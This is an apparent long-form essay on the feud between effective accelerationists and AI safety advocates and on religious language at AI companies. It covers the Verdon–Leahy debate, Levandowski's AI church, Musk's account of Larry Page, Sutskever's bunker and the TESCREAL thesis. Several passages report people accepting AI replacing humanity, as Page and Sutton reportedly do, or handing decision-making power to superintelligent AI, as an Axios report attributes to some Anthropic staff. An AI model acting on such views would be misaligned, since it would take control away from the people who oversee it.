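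Andreessen claims that slowing AI is "a form of murder" because AI could have prevented some deaths. But a delay could also save lives by giving engineers time to make AI safer. Suppose, for illustration, that a year's delay leads to a million deaths that AI would have prevented. With about eight billion people alive, the delay would still save more lives than it loses, on average, if it lowers the chance of human extinction by more than one in 8,000. Andreessen counts only the deaths from delay. He lists "existential risk" among the names of a "demoralization campaign" and never estimates how large the risk is.

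Farrell called both camps cults, so he was not excusing AI safety advocates. He complained that their quarrel pushed practical questions aside. At the British government's AI summit in November, he wrote, extinction and AI's transformative promise filled the main programme, while other subjects went to a side event called the AI Fringe. This direct criticism would be just as good without the religious comparison, which did him some harm. A reader of the essay objected that Farrell had introduced Eliezer Yudkowsky as self-taught and as a writer of Harry Potter fan fiction, neither of which has any bearing on whether Yudkowsky is right.

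### OpenAI and Forbes

On November 17, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. The Free Press described the fight as an ideological contest between e/acc and effective altruism (EA). EA, which e/acc's name puns on, is a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good. Many AI safety advocates belong to it, and wealthy EA donors have funded much of their work.

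Many accelerationists took Altman's firing as an attack by EA. Dodds, in *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future*, quotes a young entrepreneur who called it "the doomer terrorist opening salvo". Verdon wrote that nobody would trust doomers again. But a person familiar with the board's thinking told Dodds that existential risk played little part in the decision and the directors mainly feared Altman was escaping their oversight.

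Some observers doubted that either philosophy influenced the industry much. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, told Dodds that competition best explains what AI companies do and that ideologies "don't really matter that much". Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* calls both movements a thin philosophical veneer on Silicon Valley's usual impulses. If they are right, each camp overestimated how much the other's beliefs shaped events.

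Two weeks after the firing, on December 1, the Forbes reporter Emily Baker-White revealed Verdon's identity with the help of voice-matching software. Verdon gave Forbes an interview, publicly acknowledged his identity and began promoting Extropic, his computer hardware company. A week later he told his side of the story in the Upstream podcast episode *Beff Jezos on doxxing, e/acc, and why crypto will save AI* (2023).

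### Meme or movement

Mike Solana, who runs the technology publication Pirate Wires, wrote the angriest defence of Verdon, *Thot Police*. He argues that Forbes exposed a harmless man to frighten other anonymous writers away from Andreessen and his allies. Much of the essay is a serious argument for anonymous speech, which has a long history in American politics. Solana also denies that e/acc is a cult, "as Effective Altruism, for example, increasingly appears to be". He calls it "not even a movement", only a funny meme in favour of technology.

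He makes the cult charge against EA in passing, without evidence. His claim about e/acc has some support. Malcolm Collins, a campaigner for higher birth rates who looked for allies in e/acc, told Dodds that he found no conferences, meetings or foundations. But Solana himself describes e/acc as a "meme community" with Verdon as its "unofficial leader", which makes it more than a joke.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely and fears that it could kill everyone, replied within a week. He condemned Forbes for revealing Verdon's name, then called Solana's description "gaslighting" and listed things that memes do not do. Most of his points have some support elsewhere:

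| What e/acc does, according to Mowshowitz | Supporting evidence |
|---|---|
| Treats people who disagree as enemies | Andreessen's manifesto has a section called "The Enemy", though it names ideas |
| Says that its opponents are in cults | Verdon repeatedly called EA a "death cult", according to Dodds |
| Demands that people take sides | Verdon wrote that the only options were acceleration and death |
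| Puts badges of loyalty in online profiles | The New Atlantis reports that several investors and founders did so |
| Writes several manifestos | Verdon's notes and Andreessen's manifesto are two |
| Has a persecution complex | Solana urges readers to stop talking to "people who want to destroy us" |

The list shows that e/acc is a movement, but not that it is a cult, since political parties do most of the same things. Mowshowitz stops short of calling it one. One of his readers thought even "movement" went too far, because people who share a meme can become rude fanatics without forming a movement. By December, though, e/acc also had a merchandise store and had held a club night attended by hundreds.

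Mowshowitz's reply mostly criticizes accelerationists' behavior directly. It is not an excuse reply, because he doesn't use e/acc's conduct to clear EA, and he leaves Solana's charge against EA unanswered. It is not a parity argument either, because Solana gave no test for cults that Mowshowitz could apply to e/acc. Criticism of e/acc's zeal also predates Andreessen's cult charge. When Verdon launched the movement in 2022, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru complained of its "fanaticism + god complex".

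### The uses of irony

Verdon's own labels were less clear-cut than Solana's. Farrell and Dodds both report that he called e/acc a "meta-religion". On the Lex Fridman Podcast in late December, Fridman asked him whether e/acc was to some degree a cult, and he answered, "Define cult?" He then said that the group talks about thermodynamics "being our god" and sometimes does "cult-like things", but has no ceremonies or robes. Fridman added, "Not yet," and Verdon replied, "Not yet, no."

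He said openly that e/acc had grown "under the radar" because its founders hid what they took to be deep truths inside humour and memes. He explained that it is very hard to argue with a cartoon frog and take yourself seriously.

Irony of this kind lets a sympathiser take "the will of the universe" literally and find it inspiring, while supporters can tell a critic who quotes the same words that he has missed the joke. Nobody has to choose between the two readings or defend either. But people who blur their meaning have less cause to complain when others misread them. According to The New Atlantis, Grimes, a musician who moves in technology circles, had warned the founders in March 2023 that they were "freaking people out" and driving non-profits to push for regulation.

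A critic can separate irony from belief by looking for claims that people repeat when they are serious. Verdon defended his thermodynamic account of progress at length in an interview. Rohan Pandey, an engineer who organised an e/acc gathering of about 65 people, told Dodds that the work of AI builders comes from "the fundamental thermodynamic will of the universe". By this standard, the robes are a joke, but at least these two men do believe in the cosmic purpose.

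Verdon also told Fridman that cults usually don't let people defect or start competing versions, whereas e/acc encourages both. This is a sensible test for any group, but by this test EA is not a cult either, because people leave EA and the communities around it and attack them in public. Mowshowitz didn't make this argument, but it means Verdon must either withdraw "death cult" or find a better test. He could reply that the phrase refers to EA's goals and not to how it treats its members, but then he is using "cult" only as an insult. The test also misses groups that let people leave and then shun them.

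### What the founder and his followers believe

Mowshowitz's most serious accusation, which did not concern cults, was that Verdon advocates actions that Verdon himself thinks would probably kill everyone, and considers this a good outcome. Mowshowitz added that most people who use the e/acc label disagree. He wrote that surveys showed "perhaps roughly 15%" of those who put it in their Twitter profiles endorsed Verdon's position.

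That figure is weak evidence. Mowshowitz doesn't name a survey in his text, say how many people answered, or give the question they were asked. If 100 randomly chosen users had replied, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 23%, and the people who answer questions on Twitter are seldom a random sample. The wording could matter even more, because someone who would welcome a distant future in which people have gradually become machines might still say no to human extinction.

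Interviews do support his broader point that followers vary. Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, told Dodds that e/acc means solving the problems "we have at hand, here and now". Pandey likes e/acc's cosmic side and argues that a shift from biological humans to machines would be evolution rather than extinction. Mowshowitz asked followers with moderate views to drop the label and state those views directly, because the label covered contradictory positions. A critic can't refute Davidov by quoting views of Verdon's that Davidov doesn't hold.

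Several of Mowshowitz's readers said he had misread Verdon too. They quoted the 2022 notes, in which Verdon writes of carrying "the light of consciousness" to the stars. One passed on a friend's report that Verdon had said AI would not wipe people out, because a world with less consciousness would have less value. If so, Verdon and his opponents disagree about what will happen. Mowshowitz and Yudkowsky had thought the two sides disagreed only about whether it would be good, which is why Yudkowsky wondered what there was to debate.

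The readers have the stronger case on one point, because the notes show that Verdon would accept conscious successors to humanity, but not that he expects acceleration to kill the people now alive. The New Atlantis reports that the two founders have repeatedly said they support work on aligning AI with human welfare, and that Bayeslord called "reliability engineering" valuable. But Verdon could care about consciousness without caring whether humans survive, so Mowshowitz's worry about his values remains. Another reader blamed Verdon's irony and jargon for the confusion. One who had defended Verdon blamed the tone of the whole argument, saying that Mowshowitz had studied Verdon for a long time and still got his position wrong.

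### The debates

Mowshowitz gives a detailed but one-sided account of the failed debates. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered to debate Verdon, who had earlier wanted to appear on his show. Verdon refused and accused Patel of promoting worthless cryptocurrencies. Patel then offered to stream the debate live with no moderator, so that nobody could edit it unfairly, and Verdon declined again. Verdon had previously backed out of a debate with Hendrycks.

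Verdon did debate Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture. Machine Learning Street Talk released the nearly three-hour debate, *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer*, in early 2024. Its topics include the gap between "is" and "ought", competition between countries, and whether anyone should publish designs for F-16 fighter jets.

Leahy's main argument resembles a thought experiment of Nick Bostrom's. Inventing things is like drawing marbles from an urn without looking. Most are white and make life better, but a black one would destroy civilisation, and nobody can put it back. If every draw has the same chance, p, of being black, then:

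chance of surviving n draws = (1 − p)ⁿ

If each draw has a 1% chance of destroying civilisation, civilisation has a 37% chance of surviving 100 draws. Leahy said that technology in general worries him more than AI does, and that AI is only the most pressing case. He argued that a civilisation that builds everything as fast as it can will sooner or later have an accident it can't recover from.

In a long argument among readers of the LessWrong post *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate*, one commenter made the accelerationist case that technology has done good since the industrial revolution and nobody has drawn a black marble, meaning a catastrophic invention, so people should carry on. That record is less reassuring than it sounds. If each draw had a 1% chance of being black, 300 draws in a row (an invented number) would still all be safe about 5% of the time. However, this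 calculation assumes that the chance stays constant, and new technology can make later inventions safer, as vaccines can make new diseases less dangerous.

The post accuses Leahy of assuming what he had to prove. Everyone agrees that nobody should build a machine that will kill us all, and the dispute is over whether AI is one. The post also objects that Leahy took Verdon's love of growth to its extreme by asking whether e/acc should want to trigger vacuum collapse, a hypothetical event that would destroy everything in its path. The same argument could be used against someone who wants to stop AI, since human extinction would stop it too. A defender of Leahy answered that stopping AI is only a means, while Verdon treats growth as good in itself. That distinction is fair, but it may not apply to Verdon, who briefly admitted during the debate to having other basic values, according to Mowshowitz's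 *On the debate between Jezos and Leahy*.

Near the end, Leahy and Verdon discussed whether there will be time to stop later, a question that evidence could help answer. The LessWrong post predicts that AI will improve gradually, which would leave plenty of time to slow down once the danger is clear. Leahy thinks the time to slow down has already come, and he pressed Verdon to say how anyone would recognise the right moment. Verdon's camp needs an answer, because a plan to slow down later only works if somebody can tell when to do it.

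There is little evidence that the debate changed minds, and nobody appears to have polled the audience before and after. On LessWrong, where most readers already shared Leahy's fears, a post called his performance embarrassing and said he was preaching to the choir. One commenter thought he was right about everything. Another thought Verdon had won with bad arguments, but still disagreed with him.

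The tone improved during the three-hour debate. Mowshowitz found Verdon civil and often reasonable, and was surprised by how much Verdon and Leahy agreed on, but he complained that Verdon kept making a modest claim and then swapping it for a far stronger one. Afterwards Verdon went back to posting insults and memes on Twitter, and accused Leahy of calling for violence. Leahy had been making the ordinary point that laws ultimately rest on the state's power to use force. Mowshowitz defended Leahy but thought the remark was a mistake, and a commenter on the LessWrong post called one of Leahy's violent thought experiments "just plain rude".

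The cult charges were only partly to blame for this polarisation. Verdon told Fridman that Twitter rewards polarisation and that e/acc was "literally trying to polarize the tech ecosystem", in the hope of a useful conversation later. But his opponents were starting to do it too. Mowshowitz, who had complained about name-calling, described Verdon's Twitter persona as lying, trolling and raging. A commenter on his account of the debate worried that AI safety advocates were also becoming tribal, and suggested that they correct a bad argument against an accelerationist whenever they would correct the same argument against their own side.

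## Religious language at the AI companies

AI safety advocates could first apply that advice to the quotations they use to show that AI companies have their own religion. Some of these are a founder's own words. Others come from a rival with a grudge, an unnamed colleague or a party joke, and they look like stronger evidence than they are when people repeat them without the source. Cal Newport's charge that companies are "summoning a digital God" depends partly on such evidence, because it assumes that people at the companies really believe this.

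| Words | Where they come from | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "Worship" of an AI "Godhead" | Anthony Levandowski's official filings for his church, made public in 2017 | A founder's own words |
| The most successful people "create religions" | A 2013 blog post by Sam Altman, repeating a saying he had heard | A founder's own words, but about startups |
| Larry Page wanted "a digital god" | Elon Musk, in a television interview in April 2023 | A hostile witness |
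| AGI will bring about "a rapture" | An unnamed OpenAI researcher, in a 2025 book | An anonymous source describing colleagues |
| AI researchers are "building God" | Talk at San Francisco Bay Area parties | A joke |
| "The machine god" | A question from an OpenAI employee in July 2026 | An employee's own words, possibly in jest |

### A church and a blog post

Levandowski, an engineer who helped develop Google's self-driving cars, founded Way of the Future in 2015 as a nonprofit religious corporation in California (Valentino, 2024, *The Churches of Artificial Intelligence*). Few people knew of it until September 2017, when Backchannel, a technology publication owned by Wired, found the state filings and Solon (2017) reported on them in the Guardian. The church's mission was to bring about a "Godhead based on artificial intelligence" and to improve society by understanding and worshipping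 it. In *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, the humanist chaplain Epstein recounts that Levandowski used similar words when he registered with the American tax authorities.

He defended the idea that November in an interview for WIRED's *Inside Artificial Intelligence's First Church* (2017). He said AI would "effectively be a god", though not one that makes lightning or causes hurricanes, and asked what else anyone would call something a billion times smarter than the smartest human. He also predicted that a superintelligence would look after the planet better than people do and would favour those who had helped it to power. He compared humanity's choices to those of animals, asking, "Do you want to be a pet or livestock?" The phrase "machine deity" in the article is the reporter's.

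With a church, an object of worship and a reward for helpers, this is a religion on nearly any definition. But it is weak evidence about the AI companies, because Levandowski made his name in self-driving vehicles and did not run a lab trying to build AGI. He closed the church in February 2021 and gave its remaining money, a little over $172,000, to the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation. He announced a revival in November 2023 and said that a "couple thousand people" were joining him, but that figure is his own.

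Altman runs OpenAI, so his remark is much closer to the centre of the industry, but it is less about AI. In a short blog post, *Successful people*, he passed on a saying he had heard from Qi Lu, then an executive at Microsoft: successful people create companies, more successful people create countries, and the most successful create religions. Altman did not know where the saying came from. He added that the best founders are on a mission to create "something closer to a religion" and eventually find that a company is the easiest way to do it.

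In the post, Altman was explaining why big companies seldom come from "pivots", in which a startup drops its first idea for another. He meant that founders need a cause, and someone could say the same about a charity or a political campaign without professing a new religion. Blaze Media quotes an AI developer who thought that the post "fully explains OpenAI's vibe", but dates it to 2013, two years before OpenAI was founded. The post does show that Altman saw the value of devotion in a company before he had an AI company to run. *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025), a commentary from the policy research organisation RAND, puts the comparison between a remark about alien intelligence and the "rapture" quotation, where a reader would naturally take it to be about AI.

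### Musk's account of Larry Page

The claim that Page, a co-founder of Google, wanted to build a god comes from an interview Elon Musk gave to Tucker Carlson on Fox News in April 2023. Musk said he and Page used to argue about AI safety at Page's house when they were close friends. He said Page wanted digital superintelligence, "basically a digital god, if you will", as soon as possible. The "if you will" shows that "digital god" was Musk's own description, but the phrase was soon attributed to Page. *Elon Musk Claims Google Co-Founder Is Building a "Digital God"* (Al-Sibai, 2023) reproduces a widely shared tweet saying that Page had told Musk he wanted to build a "Digital God".

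Musk told the story again under oath three years later, in his lawsuit against OpenAI, with more damaging details. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* quotes his testimony that he asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page said this "would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survives". When Musk objected, Page called him a "speciesist", someone who unfairly prefers his own species. Musk told the jury that OpenAI exists because of that insult.

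Musk had strong reasons to tell the story this way. He was seeking more than $150 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft, and his case rested on the idea that he had founded OpenAI to protect humanity. He also ran a competing AI company, xAI. OpenAI's lawyer attributed the suit to "sour grapes" (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). The jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The case concerned OpenAI's conduct, so the verdict does not show whether Musk remembered Page's words correctly. The date of the conversation is also uncertain, since Musk told the court it took place in 2015, while his biographer puts the quarrel in 2013.

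Part of the story has better evidence. The physicist Max Tegmark, in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, describes Page arguing passionately that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in "cosmic evolution", and that it would be wrong to hold digital minds back. Tegmark campaigns for AI regulation, so he is not neutral either, but he published his account years before the lawsuit. The passage, as quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, expresses a teleology much like e/acc's belief that the universe favours larger and smarter civilisations, though it does not mention a god.

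Musk has also used the phrase about his own expectations. In November 2023, an interviewer asked him about copyright lawsuits against AI companies. He replied that "by the time these lawsuits are decided we'll have Digital God", who could then answer the question (Above the Law, 2023). He may have been joking. If he was forecasting, he was wrong, because American judges ruled in several such cases in 2025. Either way, a critic who treats "digital god" as proof of Page's religion should also treat it as proof of Musk's, and the evidence against Musk is stronger because he said it himself.

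An essay in The Wall Street Journal, which Slashdot quotes at length, describes a small group of AI researchers who would accept the replacement of humanity. One is Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, in 2025. The essayist asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping people out. Sutton answered that there was nothing "sacred about human DNA" and that, if people were holding the universe back, "I think it would be OK". He rejects the sacred rather than appealing to it. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, told the essayist that few people hold such views but that those who do are in very influential positions. Sutton's answer matters more than whether AI researchers use the word "god", because a voter could reasonably object to it whether or not it resembles a religious belief.

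### The "rapture" at OpenAI

In *Empire of AI*, her 2025 book about OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao reports that Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told colleagues in 2023, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI", and assured them that entering it would be optional. A researcher who was present told Hao that a group of people, Sutskever among them, "believe that building AGI will bring about a rapture", and added, "Literally, a rapture."

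The bunker claim is better supported than the "rapture" claim. According to the extract from The Atlantic that Slashdot reproduced, Hao interviewed about 90 current and former OpenAI employees, and two other sources confirmed to her that Sutskever often mentioned a bunker. The "rapture" claim comes from one person, unnamed by Hao, who was describing what other people believed. For *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker*, Hetzner and Ivanova (2025) asked OpenAI and Sutskever for comment outside normal working hours, and neither replied.

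Sutskever's stated reason for the bunker was also worldly. He thought that governments everywhere would want such a powerful technology, so the scientists who understood it would need protection. In Christian teaching, the rapture is the moment when believers rise to meet Christ, which would not require a bunker. The researcher probably used "literally" for emphasis and meant that Sutskever's group expected a sudden and total break in history, which is a millenarian expectation even without the Christian part.

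Later versions leave out most of these details. The RAND commentary reports that an OpenAI researcher spoke of "developers" who expect a rapture, and mentions neither Sutskever nor the bunker. Hao's source spoke only of "a group", and nobody has published a count, but a reader of the commentary could easily conclude that the belief was common at the company.

### Jokes and objections from inside

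If religious belief were widespread at the AI companies, their staff would be well placed to notice. Avital Balwit, chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *Searching for God in Silicon Valley* (2026) that "building God" is a running joke at Bay Area parties and that no one she has met means it literally. She adds that outsiders sometimes hear the joke as a sign of a "God-shaped hole", a spiritual need that the builders are filling with an idol. She disagrees, and thinks people do the work for other reasons and then find that it raises questions religion has always dealt with, such as what people are and what comes after them.

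Balwit's job gives her a reason to make her colleagues sound sensible, but her essay is much more personal than it needed to be if she only wanted to protect Anthropic from the religious comparison. She describes going to churches and synagogues in search of something transcendent, and admits, "I still find myself wanting to pray." She also worries about pride among people who are making decisions without precedent. Her account is good evidence that the phrase is usually a joke among the people she knows, though it doesn't rule out sincere believers elsewhere.

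Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who has predicted since the 1990s that people will merge with machines, answered "Yes" when a reporter for the Associated Press' *AI Apocalypse?* (2025) pressed him on whether he considers AI his religion. He explained that his view of the future shapes his attitude to life and what he does with it, so he seems to mean religion in the functional sense. People in the safety camp use religious language too. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, told the same news agency that AI "really is godlike", and he meant it as a warning.

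In July 2026 the phrase came up between members of the two groups that critics most often accuse of worshipping AI. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon asked Verdon whether e/acc could end anywhere but "the machine god". This is weak evidence of religion, because it is a question and both men write for an audience that enjoys irony. But it raises a serious challenge to e/acc. Verdon wants power spread among many competitors, and competition sometimes ends with a winner. If one AI system became far more capable than all the others, the process he wants to speed up could destroy the variety he values. He would need an economic or technical argument that this won't happen, whether or not anyone calls the outcome a god.

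Several people who build AI have criticised the habit in earnest. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on Twitter in March 2023 that he sometimes attributed a lot of the excitement about AGI to "misplaced religious impulses from people brought up in a secular culture". Christianity Today later quoted the remark. Clark qualified it with "sometimes" and "a lot of", and he was guessing at other people's psychology. But he knew many of those people, and the remark did not obviously benefit his company.

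On a podcast in 2024, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, complained about people in the industry who talk of building "one true AI". He said "it's almost as if they think they're creating God or something." His remark needs more caution because he was promoting Meta's AI at the time, so he was also criticising competitors. Meta has since set out to build superintelligence itself.

Amodei wrote the fullest warning in *Machines of Loving Grace*, his October 2024 essay on AI's potential benefits. He said he was often "turned off" by the way some AI company leaders and people who warn about AI risk talk about the future, as though each had to bring it about alone "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". He thought it dangerous to see practical technological goals in religious terms. Amodei belongs to both groups he criticized, since he leads an AI company and warns that AI could be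 catastrophic.

### Tegmark's prophets

Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against uncontrolled AI, applied the same comparison to the companies' leaders. In the Associated Press' *How Silicon Valley is using religious language to talk about AI* (2025), he called the heads of the four big American AI companies "modern-day prophets with four different versions of the Gospel". He said they all tell the same story, that AI is so frightening that they must build it themselves rather than leave it to others. He also described the race to superintelligence as a "pseudoreligious pursuit" of "an alternative God".

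This is the opinion of a committed opponent, and he offers no document or private conversation to support it. But some of the chief executives have publicly told the story he attributes to them. Musk said in court that he helped found OpenAI because he did not trust Page with the technology. If someone reckless is certain to build a dangerous machine, a careful person may do some good by building it first, and that reasoning isn't religious. The argument fails if the careful person's entry speeds up the race, or if governments could have stopped everyone. Musk's case suggests how badly this approach can go, because he came to distrust OpenAI too and then started another company.

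Tegmark's criticism would be just as strong if he left out the Gospel. He might reply that "prophet," unlike "competitor," conveys that each leader claims a special right to decide for everyone. A researcher at Columbia University has tried to show how the leaders' writing creates that impression.

### How two essays make AGI seem inevitable

*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares Amodei's essay with *The Intelligence Age*, which Altman published on his website on September 23, 2024. Barkett estimates that Altman's essay is about 1,000 words long and Amodei's about 10,000. Barkett borrows the term "sociotechnical imaginary" from the scholars Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim. It means a vision of a desirable future, achieved through science and technology, that institutions share and perform in public. Jasanoff and Kim developed the concept to study governments, such as how American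 officials promoted nuclear power as "Atoms for Peace". Barkett applies it to companies, which voters cannot remove as they can governments.

His method is critical discourse analysis, a kind of close reading in which a researcher asks what a text includes, what it leaves out, and whose authority its wording supports. He read each essay separately and then looked for what they shared despite their different lengths and tones. He found four moves in both:

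- The writer disclaims the role of prophet and then makes prophecies. Amodei lists his reasons for avoiding grandiose talk, and goes on to predict cures for most diseases, a doubled human lifespan and a lasting victory for liberal democracy.
- The writer presents AGI as the next stage of history. Altman moves from the Stone Age through farming and industry to an "Intelligence Age", and reduces decades of disputed research and investment to "deep learning worked".
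- The writer admits a risk and then folds it into the good news. Altman grants that AI will change jobs, then points out that nobody today wishes to be a lamplighter.
- The writer makes the company seem necessary without naming it as a business. Neither man mentions competitors, revenue or investors, and "we" sometimes means humanity and sometimes the people building AI.

Barkett argues that if personality or marketing fully explained the essays, two rivals with different cultures would have written less similar ones. He concludes that being at the front of a field with few rules pushes both towards the same story, which makes their authority look natural. He proposes public forums in which the companies have to be open about their own interests and defend their decisions as choices.

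The four moves are easy to recognise once Barkett has pointed them out, and the fourth closely matches Tegmark's complaint. Barkett's explanation, that a company's position produces the moves, is less secure. He studied only two essays, which he chose because they were alike in kind, and they aren't fully independent, since Amodei worked at OpenAI until 2020. To show that the explanation is right, a researcher would also need essays by people in other positions. Kurzweil was placing intelligent machines at the end of a long historical ascent well before OpenAI existed. If enthusiasts with no laboratory write in the same way, the style may come from the subject. Barkett calls for studies of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and he doesn't claim to know whether readers found either essay persuasive.

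He also criticizes Amodei more harshly than the text warrants. He quotes one sentence as proof of inevitability, but it contains the words "If not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency". In another passage, which the Associated Press quotes, Amodei calls the future he hopes for "a world worth fighting for" and then writes "If all of this really does happen". People don't usually fight for something they think is bound to happen. The charge of inevitability fits Altman better, because he describes the path to the Intelligence Age as already "paved".

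When Amodei says he is no prophet, Barkett takes this as a way of making the prophecy more credible. The difficulty is that, on this reading, both boasting and modesty mark a writer as a prophet. Barkett sees the problem. As a test, he proposes that honest caution should narrow the claims that come after it, and he thinks Amodei's opening fails this test. Yet Amodei also names five things that limit what intelligence can achieve, including the speed of physical experiments and the shortage of data. Barkett accepts that this is real analysis but says it mainly makes the optimistic numbers look calculated. Amodei's central guess is that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. A reader who thinks the five limits keep this tenfold speed-up from being larger will judge that Amodei passes the test.

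Barkett has found good evidence of teleology and of a claim to authority, but he has found none of worship and never says he has.

### Money as a rival explanation

A chief executive who calls his product the most important event in history may simply be trying to sell it. Barkett grants that this reading is "not wrong". Talk of inevitability keeps a company's valuation high, and talk of curing disease helps with regulators. Robert Geraci, the professor of religious studies who wrote about "apocalyptic AI" in 2010, told the Associated Press that the fantasy "wasn't really generating a lot of money" twenty years ago, but that Altman now has a financial incentive to announce that AGI is near.

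Commercial interest can explain why ideas from the fringe are now, in Geraci's words, "kind of everywhere", but not where they began. Geraci first noticed the religious language in the early 2000s, and Kurzweil was using it in the 1990s, before anyone could raise billions with it. Geraci suspects that technologists who have given up ordinary religion look for transcendence in their work. Clark guessed the same, and the idea is hard to test.

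If the religious talk were only advertising, people would presumably drop it in private, when no investors or customers could hear. Sutskever talked about the bunker to his own scientists, which suggests that he meant it. But a company that competes for scarce researchers also gains a lot if they believe that nothing else they could do matters as much. Hao told Democracy Now! that Altman chose to make OpenAI a nonprofit because he saw that he could not compete with Google on capital. On her account, the mission was a recruiting advantage from the start. According to Big Think's summary of her view, nobody in the 2023 fight over Altman's job disputed the goal of making AGI benefit humanity, but the two sides disagreed about whether private investment would help or corrupt it.

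Belief and profit therefore seem to have reinforced each other, and a person can sincerely hold a belief while earning a fortune from it. An essayist in The Immanent Frame, a scholarly publication on religion and secularism, argues that AI's religious side sometimes draws attention away from the industry's power and from material harms such as those caused by mining. That could be true whether or not the speakers believed what they said.

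A profit motive does not make a forecast false. An umbrella shop gains from a forecast of rain, but its customers can check the forecast by looking at the sky.

### What the record supports

In 2013, when Altman wrote his post, an expectation of human-level AI within a few decades rested mostly on hope and extrapolation. By late 2026 it rested on measurements. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks the "time horizon" of leading models, which is the length of task, in the working time of a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. The tasks are largely software work. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026 METR reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that rate held:

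time horizon after m months = 27 hours × 2^(m ÷ 3.6)

After a year the horizon would be about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Nobody knows whether the trend will last, but the forecast will have failed if the best models are still at around 30 hours in November 2027. Andreessen complained in 2023 that AI safety advocates had no testable hypothesis, but both camps now have one on the narrower question of how capable AI is becoming.

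Mathematics provides a different kind of evidence. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. Anyone with enough computing power can run the check, so a sceptic doesn't have to trust Anthropic's enthusiasm or its accounts.

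These results make it reasonable to expect very capable AI, and unfair to call that expectation a faith, but they do not support the promises of paradise that sometimes come with it. Kurzweil expects that by 2045 people will have merged with AI and multiplied their intelligence a millionfold. Tegmark, who takes the danger of superintelligence very seriously, told the Associated Press that the scientific case for this is "in no way stronger" than the case for an afterlife. Trends in AI performance on software tasks do not show whether a human mind can move into a machine and still be the same person.

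Amodei's prediction of a doubled lifespan, for now an informed hope, falls in between. Doctors could eventually confirm or refute this medical claim, but that would take far longer than the days a computer needs to check a proof. The oldest person on record lived to 122, and no trial could show within ten years that people now live to 150. Animal studies and measures of ageing in the body might give earlier hints.

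The same limit applies to AI safety advocates. METR's figures show that AI is becoming more capable, which makes a catastrophe easier to imagine, but they don't show that a capable AI would act against people or that engineers could not prevent it. Those claims need evidence about how AI systems behave.

### Who should decide

Levandowski thought a superintelligence would run the planet better than people do, and that people should prepare to let it. Nine years later, the leaders of the largest AI companies publicly argued about a similar question. On November 25, 2026, the news site Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited earlier remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Altman and Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, both argued for keeping people in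 charge, without naming Anthropic.

Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, and said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

None of the leaders appears to have used religious terms. "Free will" comes closest, since theologians have long argued about it, but here it meant control over human affairs. The companies compete for customers and staff, and each could gain from appearing to put people first, so the statements are imperfect evidence of what the leaders believe. They are still more useful to a legislator than most of the talk about gods. Amodei's distinction can be tested on specific cases. Few people object to an AI that steers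 a car, but most would not let one choose a government. A hospital that lets an AI decide which patient gets the last intensive-care bed is both delegating a task and deciding whose life comes first.

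## The TESCREAL thesis, which places both camps in one religion

Max Tegmark calls the race to superintelligence a pseudoreligious pursuit, but some critics of the AI companies put his Future of Life Institute in the same religion. The best known are Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and Émile Torres, a philosopher who writes about human extinction. In 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven ideologies they regard as one movement, and in April 2024 the journal *First Monday* published their full argument. On *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page of readings, DAIR calls a cryptocurrency tycoon's $665 million gift to Tegmark's organisation a "TESCREAL donation".

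### Seven ideologies and their funders

Gebru and Torres wanted to know why so many people in AI treat building AGI as an obvious goal. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, explains that they read the leading figures' own writing, followed reporting on who paid for what, and drew on histories of eugenics. They concluded that the goal came from these ideologies:

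| Ideology | Central idea | Beginnings |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to outgrow the limits of body and mind | The word spread from 1957 |
| Extropianism | Intelligence and life should expand without limit, helped by free markets | Extropy Institute, 1988 |
| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will soon break history in two, and people should help it along | The word dates from 1991 |
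| Cosmism (modern) | Humans merged with machines should remake the universe | Ben Goertzel's manifesto, 2010 |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better, above all about AI | LessWrong, 2009 |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good | Oxford, around 2009 to 2011 |
| Longtermism | Improving the far future is a key moral priority | Oxford, late 2010s |

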